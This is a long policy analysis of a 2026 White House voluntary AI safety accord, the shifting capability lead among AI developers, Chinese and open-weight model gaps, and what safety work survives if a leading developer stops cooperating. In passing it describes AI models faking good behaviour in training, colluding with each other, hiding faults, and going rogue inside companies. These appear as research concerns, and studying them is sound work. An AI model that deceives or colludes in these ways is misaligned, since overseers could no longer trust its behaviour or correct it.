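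Zuckerberg wrote the first draft of Trump's AI accord. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, recounts press reports that the idea came from his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Huang then helped win over the other guests at the White House lunch. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that administration officials also helped shape the text.

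The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Safety advocates replied that this does not make it enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that each company can choose its own auditor and that the accord prescribes no testing method. On October 4 Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the early announcements that gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord.

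The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the task force met with the six companies and agreed on five deadlines, three at the end of December and two at the end of January (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*). Companies must hire an auditor by December 31, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

The White House has made the accord's promises more specific than the 2023 commitments and added dates, but companies still don't have to show the public that they have kept them. Wang and colleagues criticised the same flaw in the 2023 commitments and recommended requiring companies to publish evidence of what they had done, perhaps within six months.

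### The case for promises without penalties

Defenders of the accord can point first to its speed. The companies signed a text about a week after a conversation at dinner and agreed on deadlines two months later. Congress had been debating AI for years, and Johnson told reporters that an earlier House report on AI had already been "rendered obsolete" by progress in the technology.

Promises are also easier to revise than laws, which helps when nobody yet knows the best way to monitor an AI agent. Companies can try different methods and adopt whichever works. Clayton has compared this with finance, where regulators developed models of risk together with the banks. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but noted that it left questions open.

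The signatories are another point in the accord's favour. Meta and xAI, which had resisted all or part of the EU's code of practice, have accepted outside auditors, at least in principle. Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start". Trump had called warnings of AI disaster a hoax earlier the same month, yet he signed a text that treats models hacking into computers as a real problem.

The commitment could also help bring about a law. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". California and the EU have already done this with safety frameworks, which companies first wrote voluntarily. A legislator can argue more easily for compulsory audits if six large companies already have auditors.

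The strongest criticism is that the accord could just as easily delay a law. Trump still opposes federal regulation, and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in place of regulation. The 2023 signatories also presented their commitments as a bridge to future laws, but more than three years later Congress has not passed a law for frontier models. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the danger. A voluntary commitment does not change that race, because a company that breaks it can still gain customers from one that keeps it.

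Some promises may remain voluntary even after a law takes effect. In May, OpenAI published a separate document for its duties under California and EU law. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its safety work and includes practices that go beyond those duties. This is a sensible way to organise legal paperwork, but it may leave the most ambitious promises in the document that regulators are least able to enforce.

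The accord may also add little to what the best companies already do. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised outside evaluators employee-like access. According to the article, the most important part may be the companies' agreement to meet regularly about safety standards, if that protects them from antitrust suits, which no court has yet decided.

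### What would count as keeping the accord

The White House has not explained how anyone will judge compliance. The wording leaves room for a company to meet every deadline and change very little:

| Deadline | Promise | Convincing evidence | Bare compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A team with its own staff and the power to delay a release | A new name for an existing team |
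| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A named auditor who can examine internal models and publish findings | A consultant who reads documents the company has selected |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | Dated steps that outsiders can check | General aims for 2027 |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place | Published standards that say what happens when a model fails | Private standards that describe what the company already does |
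| January 31, 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance | A meeting with the auditor, followed by a public summary | A short meeting before the auditor has found anything |

Some failures would be obvious. A company will have broken its word if it has not hired an auditor by January 1 or has announced no roadmap. But the companies only "will aim to" hold the board review by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Standard, so a company that tried and failed to arrange a meeting would not have broken its commitment. Other failures could stay hidden, since only the roadmap has to be public.

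The deadlines will be a better test of some companies than of others. Anthropic already has METR's staff working inside the company, so it can probably meet the auditor requirement with little extra effort. Meta, xAI and Nvidia have publicly disclosed fewer such arrangements, and giving an auditor real access would be a bigger change for any of them. An independent committee may also be a weaker check at a company whose chief executive controls most of the shareholder votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta.

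The deadlines leave the boards little to review. The internal standards and the committee meeting are both due by January 31, so a committee could meet before the standards exist. An auditor hired on December 31 would have had one month to study highly complex systems. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the task force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days of the task force's creation, which would be about February 1. If the report includes each company's record, readers can compare that record with the company's own announcements.

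None of the five deadlines requires a company to delay a product, so meeting them all would be weak evidence of how companies would act when safety is expensive. A harder test would come if an auditor found a serious fault three weeks before an important launch. The board committee would have to make sure the company fixed the fault, but the accord does not require the company to fix it before the launch. If the company released the model on time, the public would learn of the fault only if the auditor's contract allowed the auditor to publish it.

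## How likely leadership is to pass to less cooperative actors

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three companies that have recently held the lead in AI capabilities, have all signed the White House accord. On Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the lead passed from one company to another at least seven times between September 2024 and November 2026, always among these three. Google twice took the lead in 2025 and lost it within a month.

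On that record, the lead is close to certain to change again within a year, but all three companies accept outside testing. Anthropic, for example, had AISI, METR and Frontier Design evaluate Fable 5.2 before its release, according to Hindustan Times. The greater danger to safety work is that a less cooperative company catches up with them, or that one of the three becomes less cooperative while it is ahead.

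### How long a lead lasts

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index when Anthropic released it on November 9, 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter that week. The previous high was 169, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which gives a rough way to turn points into time:

5 points ÷ 14 points a year ≈ 0.36 years ≈ 4.3 months

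This lead lasted eight days, until OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Epoch AI found that Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2.

The conversion shows how long the frontier usually takes to advance by five points, but not when a rival will release its next model, which may already have been in training for months. If a company had planned to use its 4.3-month lead for safety work, a competitor would have caught up almost immediately.

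The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% range for the earlier Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so a five-point gap between two models may be partly noise. A company can lead overall while trailing on particular tasks. Fable 5.2 beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a software engineering test, 69.9% to 61.2%, but lost on a test of business workflows, 51.4% to 53.9%.

The American companies that worry safety advocates most, xAI and Meta, were further back. In August their best models scored 156.2 and 155.2, against 162.5 for Claude Fable 5. At a rate of 14 points a year, they were five to six months behind. Measured from the date when a leading model first scored as well, both were about six months behind. The best Chinese developers were about as close to the front as xAI and Meta, with Moonshot's Kimi K3 scoring 157.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scoring 156.4. The differences between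 these four companies' scores are too small to rank them.

### How far behind the Chinese and open-weight developers are

The Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention in July by beating Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which builds the part of a website or app that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this with earlier estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up.

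Most estimates of the gap are longer. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models using Epoch AI's index. CAISI, which tests Chinese models as part of its official duties, covers June's strongest open-weight model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a separate estimate for hacking ability. The most recent comparison is Raschka's from December, summarised in Japanese in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

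| Estimate by | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2, hacking only | 4–7 months |
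| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights released in November 2026 | About 2 months at release, 3 by December 3 |

Some of the disagreement over how far open-weight models lag closed ones comes from when people measure. Raschka measures on the day a company publishes a model's weights, counting back to the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. An open-weight developer's lag is smallest on release day and grows daily until its next model, so by December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Edwards and Emberson average over every day in their period, including the long waits between releases.

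The estimated lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. When they required a strictly higher score instead, the estimated lag grew from four months to six.

The choice of tests probably matters most. Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, so scores may exaggerate a model's general ability. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI includes tests that developers have not seen. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on CAISI's private software test the model did significantly worse than the older Opus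 4.6.

Easy tests also hide differences between models, so an index that gives weight to tests nearly every model passes will make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. On a set of school competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

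CAISI is not neutral, since the White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and the state of international competition. But it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up properly. Its estimates for hacking are close to those of the British testers and Epoch AI. CAISI has since stopped publishing reports on individual models, so newer estimates will have to come mostly from others.

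### What the unreleased models hide

All these comparisons depend on which American models the testers could use. The best public model in CAISI's ExploitBench results, GPT-5.5, scored 40.7%, about 19 percentage points above GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, scored nearly 36 points above GLM-5.2, so leaving it out would have cut the measured gap almost in half.

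Safeguards can distort scores even for public models. When Claude Fable 5 declined a task, it could hand the task to the weaker Opus 4.8, and it did so for roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that evaluators had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and what a customer would get.

Suppose the best open-weight model is three months behind the best public one, and an American company has had a better model running internally for another three months. The open-weight developer is then six months behind the real frontier. The gap could be smaller, because Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, and some now wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights. Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence who is ahead.

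It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. The average lag of open-weight models on Epoch AI's index grew slightly, from three months in 2023–25 to four in early 2026. The British institute found that the lag in hacking shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an analysis by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, which campaigns for open models. Using METR's time horizons, Mozilla estimated that open models are about 4.4 months behind, but that their horizons double every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 for closed models.

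If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. They start 0.8 of a doubling behind (4.4 ÷ 5.5) and gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month (1/3.9 − 1/5.5). This forecast is weak because a developer that is behind can copy proven methods, but would have to find its own once it caught up. Chinese developers also have far less computing power, partly because of export controls. Still, the forecast makes it hard to dismiss a Chinese or open-weight leader as a distant possibility.

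### The dispute over distillation

Whether Chinese developers could overtake American ones depends partly on how much they rely on American models. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training on American models' outputs. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) notes that developers complain of terms-of-service violations rather than copyright infringement, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights.

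The White House had already hinted in July at sanctions and at a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published an open letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of the week. Google and OpenAI, which both sell closed models, signed a day after the letter appeared.

An unnamed American official told Reuters in November that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese developers are closing the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, a Chinese company would struggle to take the lead, because once it caught up it would have no better model to distill from.

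The evidence from Kimi K3 is mixed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the best American models at hacking, despite its strong general scores. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may be the reason. This would make sense if American models' safeguards kept their hacking skills out of the answers a competitor could collect. But Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, says its next model did far better on a hacking test even after the company deliberately held it back, so whatever caused the weakness did not last long. In his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert credits Kimi K3 to good work on data, algorithms and training tools by a company with "far, far fewer resources".

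Efforts to stop distillation could also hurt safety research. A developer can make copying harder by hiding its model's raw reasoning, blocking unusual queries and closing accounts that send too many. But outside researchers need to read that reasoning and send unusual queries thousands of times.

### Whether xAI and Meta would cooperate less

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers in its *AI Safety Index* of winter 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, while xAI and Meta each got a D or lower. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that its main rivals usually publish with a new model. It published one the next month.

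Meta's and xAI's records have both improved since. xAI now lets CAISI test its models. Meta, unlike xAI, joined METR's study of internal models in early 2026. Both companies have promised to hire outside auditors.

Meta has also stopped publishing the weights of its best models. It released its Llama models openly but kept Muse Spark closed. This prevents outsiders from studying Meta's newest work without permission, but it also prevents criminals from downloading it and removing the safeguards. The change made Meta more or less cooperative depending on whether a safety plan relies more on outside research or on preventing misuse.

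All of this happened while the two companies were about six months behind the leader. A company in that position has little to lose from an outside test, because its model rarely has a dangerous ability that the leader's model lacks, and the company gains some respectability. Their conduct so far is therefore weak evidence of what they would do with a model that nobody else could match.

### Whether Chinese developers would cooperate less

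China regulates its AI developers more tightly than the US government does, though mainly for purposes other than AI safety. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering many kinds of AI service to the Chinese public. The assessment focuses on a model's outputs, including political content. The rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they do not cover the internal use that worries METR and Apollo Research.

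In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments that included testing their models for dangers. But some leading ones have been slow to write frontier safety frameworks, as the Seoul commitments showed.

Tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 found weaker safeguards than in American models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking questions, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models that CAISI tested. It was, however, harder to hijack than other open-weight models. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objection. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* argues that open-weight developers are further behind on safety than on capability. It adds that the White House's voluntary framework for testing hacking skills reportedly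 does not cover open models, so their developers have not refused this test.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best evidence that a Chinese developer will sacrifice some capability for safety. Before publishing the weights on November 4, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's October report on the release. For an open-weight model, this is a better precaution than training it to refuse, because users can easily remove refusals but would have to teach the model whatever was left out of its training.

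The sacrifice was limited, though. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the improvement and then made it available to everyone. The scores are also the company's own. Still, no Western government had asked for the change, and Moonshot gave up some performance in a market where buyers compare scores.

A safer developer is also not necessarily a more cooperative one. If a Chinese company led, it might tell the Chinese government a great deal about its models and the British government nothing. British and American testers could examine Kimi K3 within days of its launch because Moonshot put it on sale, and they could run GLM-5.2 themselves because Z.ai published the weights. They could do neither with a leading Chinese model that its developer kept for internal use. Chinese companies also do not always publish weights, as Alibaba showed in November with Qwen4-Max.

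### The argument that self-interest is enough

Some people think the worry about who leads is overstated, because any leading company has its own reasons to cooperate. Its customers want models that do not leak data or delete files. Its government wants to know whether a new model can break into military computers. It has the most to lose from a disaster that brings lawsuits or a ban, and it needs outside experts to find flaws that its own staff missed.

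A fair amount of evidence supports the view that a change of leader would disrupt safety work for a few months, until the new leader discovered the same incentives. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have different origins and leaders, yet all three let outsiders test their models. xAI and Meta moved in the same direction as they grew. The Trump administration took office hostile to safety regulation but ended up with more testing agreements than its predecessor. Even Moonshot, which answers to none of the same people, held back some hacking ability.

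However, a self-interested company considers only the harm it would suffer itself. Suppose a two-month delay would cost a developer $500 million in sales and lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The accident would do $100 billion of damage, of which the developer would pay $20 billion. The delay would therefore reduce expected damage by $1 billion, but the developer would save only $200 million of that, so a self-interested developer would release the model on time. The gap between the total damage and the developer's share is widest for the worst accidents, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

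Customers may not push very hard for safety either. @IT reports that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. Many of those customers evidently accepted weaker safeguards for a lower price. OpenRouter is only part of the market, and closed developers took 96% of model revenue there between May and September 2025. But it is hard to find signs that buyers punish developers for poor safety testing.

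Self-interest also favours some kinds of cooperation over others. A developer gains from a test that finds a bug before launch. It gains much less from letting the tester publish an embarrassing result, or from waiting while a researcher works out whether its model is deceiving people. The argument from self-interest is therefore more convincing for security testing, which most leading developers would probably continue, than for restraint. It is least reliable near the end of a close race, when a company may believe that finishing first is worth almost any risk.

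### How a leader can change without losing its lead

A leading developer can also keep its lead but become less cooperative, and government pressure could contribute to this. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The US government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

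Courts have disagreed about whether the government can lawfully designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, which was made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

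The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This precedent is troubling because many safety plans rely on developers being able to stop some kinds of misuse by restricting a model after selling it. Any company that hopes to sell to the Pentagon now has a reason to give up that ability, or never to ask for limits. Anthropic kept its position and its lead, but a company with less money or a less stubborn chief executive might have settled.

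State pressure can also change who leads the market. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on Epoch AI's index when the Commerce Department's order took it off sale in June. Until it returned, the strongest model customers could use was OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored less than a point lower.

Pressure from investors usually takes effect more slowly. In an analysis cited by @IT, the research firm RedMonk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have to keep growing and charge profitable prices to justify valuations close to $1 trillion. Cheap open-weight models make both harder. A company under this pressure might give testers four days instead of seven, or decide that a borderline test result does not justify a delay.

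New managers could cooperate less, because much of today's cooperation depends on promises by particular people, such as Amodei and Altman, that might not bind their successors. A company can also change course under the same chief executive, as Meta did under Zuckerberg when it stopped releasing its best models openly.

The most likely way for safety work to lose a cooperative leader is probably for a current leader to become less cooperative. xAI, Meta or a Chinese developer would have to make up months of progress and then be less cooperative than the company it passed. A current leader would only have to change its mind, as Anthropic did about its promise to pause, though it gave METR much deeper access in the same year.

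It would also be the hardest change to notice, because nobody publishes a score for how much each developer lets testers see, how long the testers get, or how often the developer acts on what they find. By contrast, Epoch AI can usually report within days that one company's model has passed another's.

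## What fails and what remains if the leader does not cooperate

If the leading developer stopped cooperating, some safety work would end immediately, some would continue on older models and slowly go out of date, and some would barely change. The damage would depend partly on how many safeguards rely on that company's goodwill, because those safeguards could all fail together.

### How one shared condition can defeat several safeguards

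Suppose there are four safeguards against some AI disaster: an outside test, a promise to pause, a tool for detecting deception and a review by a safety institute. Each fails 30% of the time, and the disaster happens only if all four fail. If they fail independently, so that the failure of one makes the others no more likely to fail, the chance of disaster is small:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.8%

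Now suppose that all four need the leading developer's cooperation, and that there is a 20% chance it will refuse. If it refuses, every safeguard fails. If it cooperates, each fails independently 12.5% of the time. Taken alone, each safeguard still fails 30% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3), so anyone who assessed them one by one would find nothing different. But the chance that all four fail is now about 25 times higher:

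0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁴ ≈ 20%

| Safeguards in place | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| Four independent ones | 0.8% |
| Four that need a willing leader | 20.02% |
| Five that need a willing leader | 20.002% |
| Four that need a willing leader, plus one that does not and fails 60% of the time | 12% |

The fifth safeguard that needs the leader's cooperation adds almost nothing because it fails in the same cases as the other four, even though it fails half as often as the safeguard that doesn't need cooperation. Halving the chance that the leader refuses would cut the joint failure rate to 10%, a slightly larger reduction than adding the unreliable but independent safeguard would bring.

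*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons for engineers from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, makes the general point that when each barrier rarely fails on its own, even a small shared cause can account for most of the risk that they all fail. The paper also warns that an independent barrier may still be inadequate if it fails too often or acts too late. Chip controls and better public defences are the obvious candidates for the independent safeguard here, but nobody knows whether a 60% failure rate is too high or too low for them.

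These numbers are invented, and the assumption that a refusal defeats every safeguard is too strong, since outsiders could still test whatever the leader sold to the public. But the result doesn't depend on that assumption. If each safeguard had a 20% chance of working after a refusal, and still failed 30% of the time overall, all four would fail together about 8% of the time, ten times the figure for independent safeguards.

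*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on. One is that Google will devote enough computing power to alignment research instead of something more profitable. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight held would be only 43%. The essay recommends adding measures that still work if one of the main plan's conditions turns out to be false. Measures that don't need a developer willing to cooperate are a good place to start, since so many plans take that willingness for granted.

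### What a reluctant developer would still pay for

Even a developer that lets nobody in will use some alignment techniques on its own models. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked which techniques would fail under the same conditions. They compared seven:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they like more common.
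- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI does the rating, following written principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which researchers hope will learn to outperform its teacher.
- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner.
- In representation engineering, researchers find the internal activity that accompanies a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress it.
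- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the combined result.
- Scientist AI is a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts things without pursuing goals of its own.

They then considered seven conditions that might make these techniques fail. One is that developers are unwilling or unable to bear the safety tax, and the other six are technical.

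| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Techniques that should survive | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not pay much for safety | Scientist AI, amplification | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Representation engineering, amplification | Scientist AI |
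| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Debate, Scientist AI, amplification | None |
| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | RLHF, representation engineering, amplification | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, amplification | None |
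| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, amplification | None |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI | Scientist AI | None |

A reluctant developer would still be willing to use RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation because they fit the way companies already train models. RLHF also makes a model more useful, so a company would want it even if it didn't care about preventing catastrophe. But the three techniques share nearly all their technical weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those weaknesses but have much greater practical drawbacks. A Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and amplification needs a person to split up every task.

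If the leader uses only the four techniques that the table marks as affordable, representation engineering would cover several weaknesses of the other three. But all four could fail if a model learned early to fake good behaviour, or if its good behaviour did not carry over to new situations. Debate might catch the deception, but it takes several rounds of argument and a human judge, so a company in a hurry might not use it.

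Dung and Mai are hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, since bad generalisation is the only condition that would make both fail. Nobody has yet shown that debate works inside a frontier model, or that a small amount of it is enough. They also suggest that governments fund the expensive techniques, because a public project would not risk losing customers to a rival. This would pay for the research, but it would not make a private leader replace its best product with a weaker one. However, they note that a Scientist AI might also serve as a check on other systems.

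The table contains informed guesses, which the paper calls exploratory, about only a sample of techniques. It also doesn't always match the text. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but according to the discussion, AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. The broad split between techniques that require little from developers and those that require a lot seems more reliable than any single entry.

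### What each shift would take away

How a reluctant leader affects outside safety work depends on how its reluctance arises. Some of the four channels that require its consent would be disrupted more than others.

| Channel | The leader shares less | A less willing domestic rival leads | A government restricts sharing | A foreign or open-weight developer leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Outsiders lose the best model's internals | Work continues on the old leader's models | Company staff continue, others may lose access | Outsiders get everything if the weights are open, and nothing if they are closed |
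| Testing before release | Less time, fewer versions or none | Depends on the new leader's agreements | Continues for favoured testers only | Probably starts at launch |
| Voluntary commitments | Weaken, perhaps unnoticed | Old promises stop covering the best model | Remain, but an order can override them | Only the new leader's own promises count |
| Safety institutes | Keep their staff but lose early models | Must negotiate again | The host's institute may gain while others lose | British and American institutes both become outsiders |

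Outsiders would immediately lose access to whatever only the company can supply, such as unreleased models, versions without safeguards, raw reasoning and records of internal use. METR's study of rogue AI agents inside four companies relied on such material. If the company also stopped publishing incident reports that no law requires, outsiders might not know what to ask about.

Other knowledge would become outdated. Testers' past results would be a poorer guide to the leader's abilities with each new model it built. If hacking abilities keep doubling every four months, as AISI estimated in April, a tester shut out for a year would have last examined a model with an eighth of the newest one's hacking ability. Interpretability researchers could keep working on open-weight models, but those trail the frontier by months, and a technique that works on them may not work on the leader's next design.

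Published methods, trained researchers, tests of products on sale and legal duties would last longest. The legal duties would apply to any new leader subject to the same law. A July 2026 test by UK AISI and CAISI gives some idea of what British and American officials could still do if a Chinese company led. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking skills. They had given the model ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. They estimate the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it once and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

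A week is fast, but the testers could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models. They also benefited from Kimi K3's weak safeguards, while for the American models they had versions with some safeguards switched off. If a foreign leader sold a model with good safeguards and refused to switch them off, British and American testers would struggle to find out what it could really do.

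If the leading developer released its models with open weights, interpretability researchers would benefit greatly, but AISI warns that the hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reports. Moonshot seems aware of the problem and says it aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

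Keeping that promise is fairly easy while American models are better at hacking. If Moonshot's models became the best at hacking, it would have to weaken its top model considerably or keep the weights private, and outside researchers would then lose the access that makes an open-weight leader attractive. China's government might also restrict what foreigners could see. In October it proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. The draft covers much less than frontier models as a whole, but it shows that Beijing can control exports too.

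If the leader itself stopped cooperating, the result would be closest to the calculation above, because one decision could weaken all four channels. Government restrictions usually do less damage to safety work as a whole. When the White House reportedly told companies to withhold models from AISI, American agencies could still test them, and the companies' own safety teams could continue their work. A closed foreign leader could be worst for British and American testers, because they would also lose the legal backstop, although the leader's own government might still learn a good deal.

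### A careless leader and careless equals

Technical researchers have thought about how to work on safety at a company that does not much want it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, describes such a company in *Ten people on the inside*. Its executives sometimes talk about the dangers of AI but do not take misalignment seriously, though ten employees do. Shlegeris thinks this situation is quite likely if powerful AI arrives soon, and worries that too many plans assume a responsible company with a large lead.

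His advice depends on who else has powerful AI. If a careless company is clearly ahead, the responsible companies behind it should perhaps worry less about their own models and more about producing research that the leader can use, because the leader's model is the most likely to cause a disaster. If several companies are level and some of them are careless, employees of a careless company should concentrate on stopping it from doing serious harm. They can leave research that benefits everyone to colleagues elsewhere, who have equally good models and more support.

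Three companies currently trade the lead, so the race looks more like a group of equals. The case of the careless leader becomes more relevant if AI speeds up its own development enough to turn a small lead into a large one.

Safety research meant for a careless leading developer has to be exportable, meaning that another company can adopt it without much help. Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* uses exportability as one of three tests for choosing what to work on, along with how much safety a measure provides for the resources it takes and how much it gains from an early start. Exportability matters especially for security, because a thief who wants a frontier model will steal it from the company with the worst protection. Better security at one careful company may only send the thief to another. Clymer suggests persuading chipmakers to build security features into their chips, though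 a company would still have to switch them on and use them properly.

Clymer's plan gives a company that is losing the race another option, which he calls "self-destruction". The company could let itself be overtaken and devote its computing power to safety research, and the sacrifice might make its warnings more believable. With an uncooperative leader, the value of this option would depend heavily on whether that leader used any of the research.

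Publishing a good method evidently does not get every company to adopt it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, found more than a hundredfold difference in the cost of breaking four leading models' safeguards, even though other developers were already using publicly described defences against every weakness it found.

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* objects more broadly that safety research can put reckless companies ahead. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The essay concedes that this could be wrong, since even the worst companies might adopt a little of the research, and a reckless company might lose more time to a serious failure than a careful one loses to tests. But it adds that an advanced misaligned model might hide its faults until too late, so the reckless company would not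 be set back in time.

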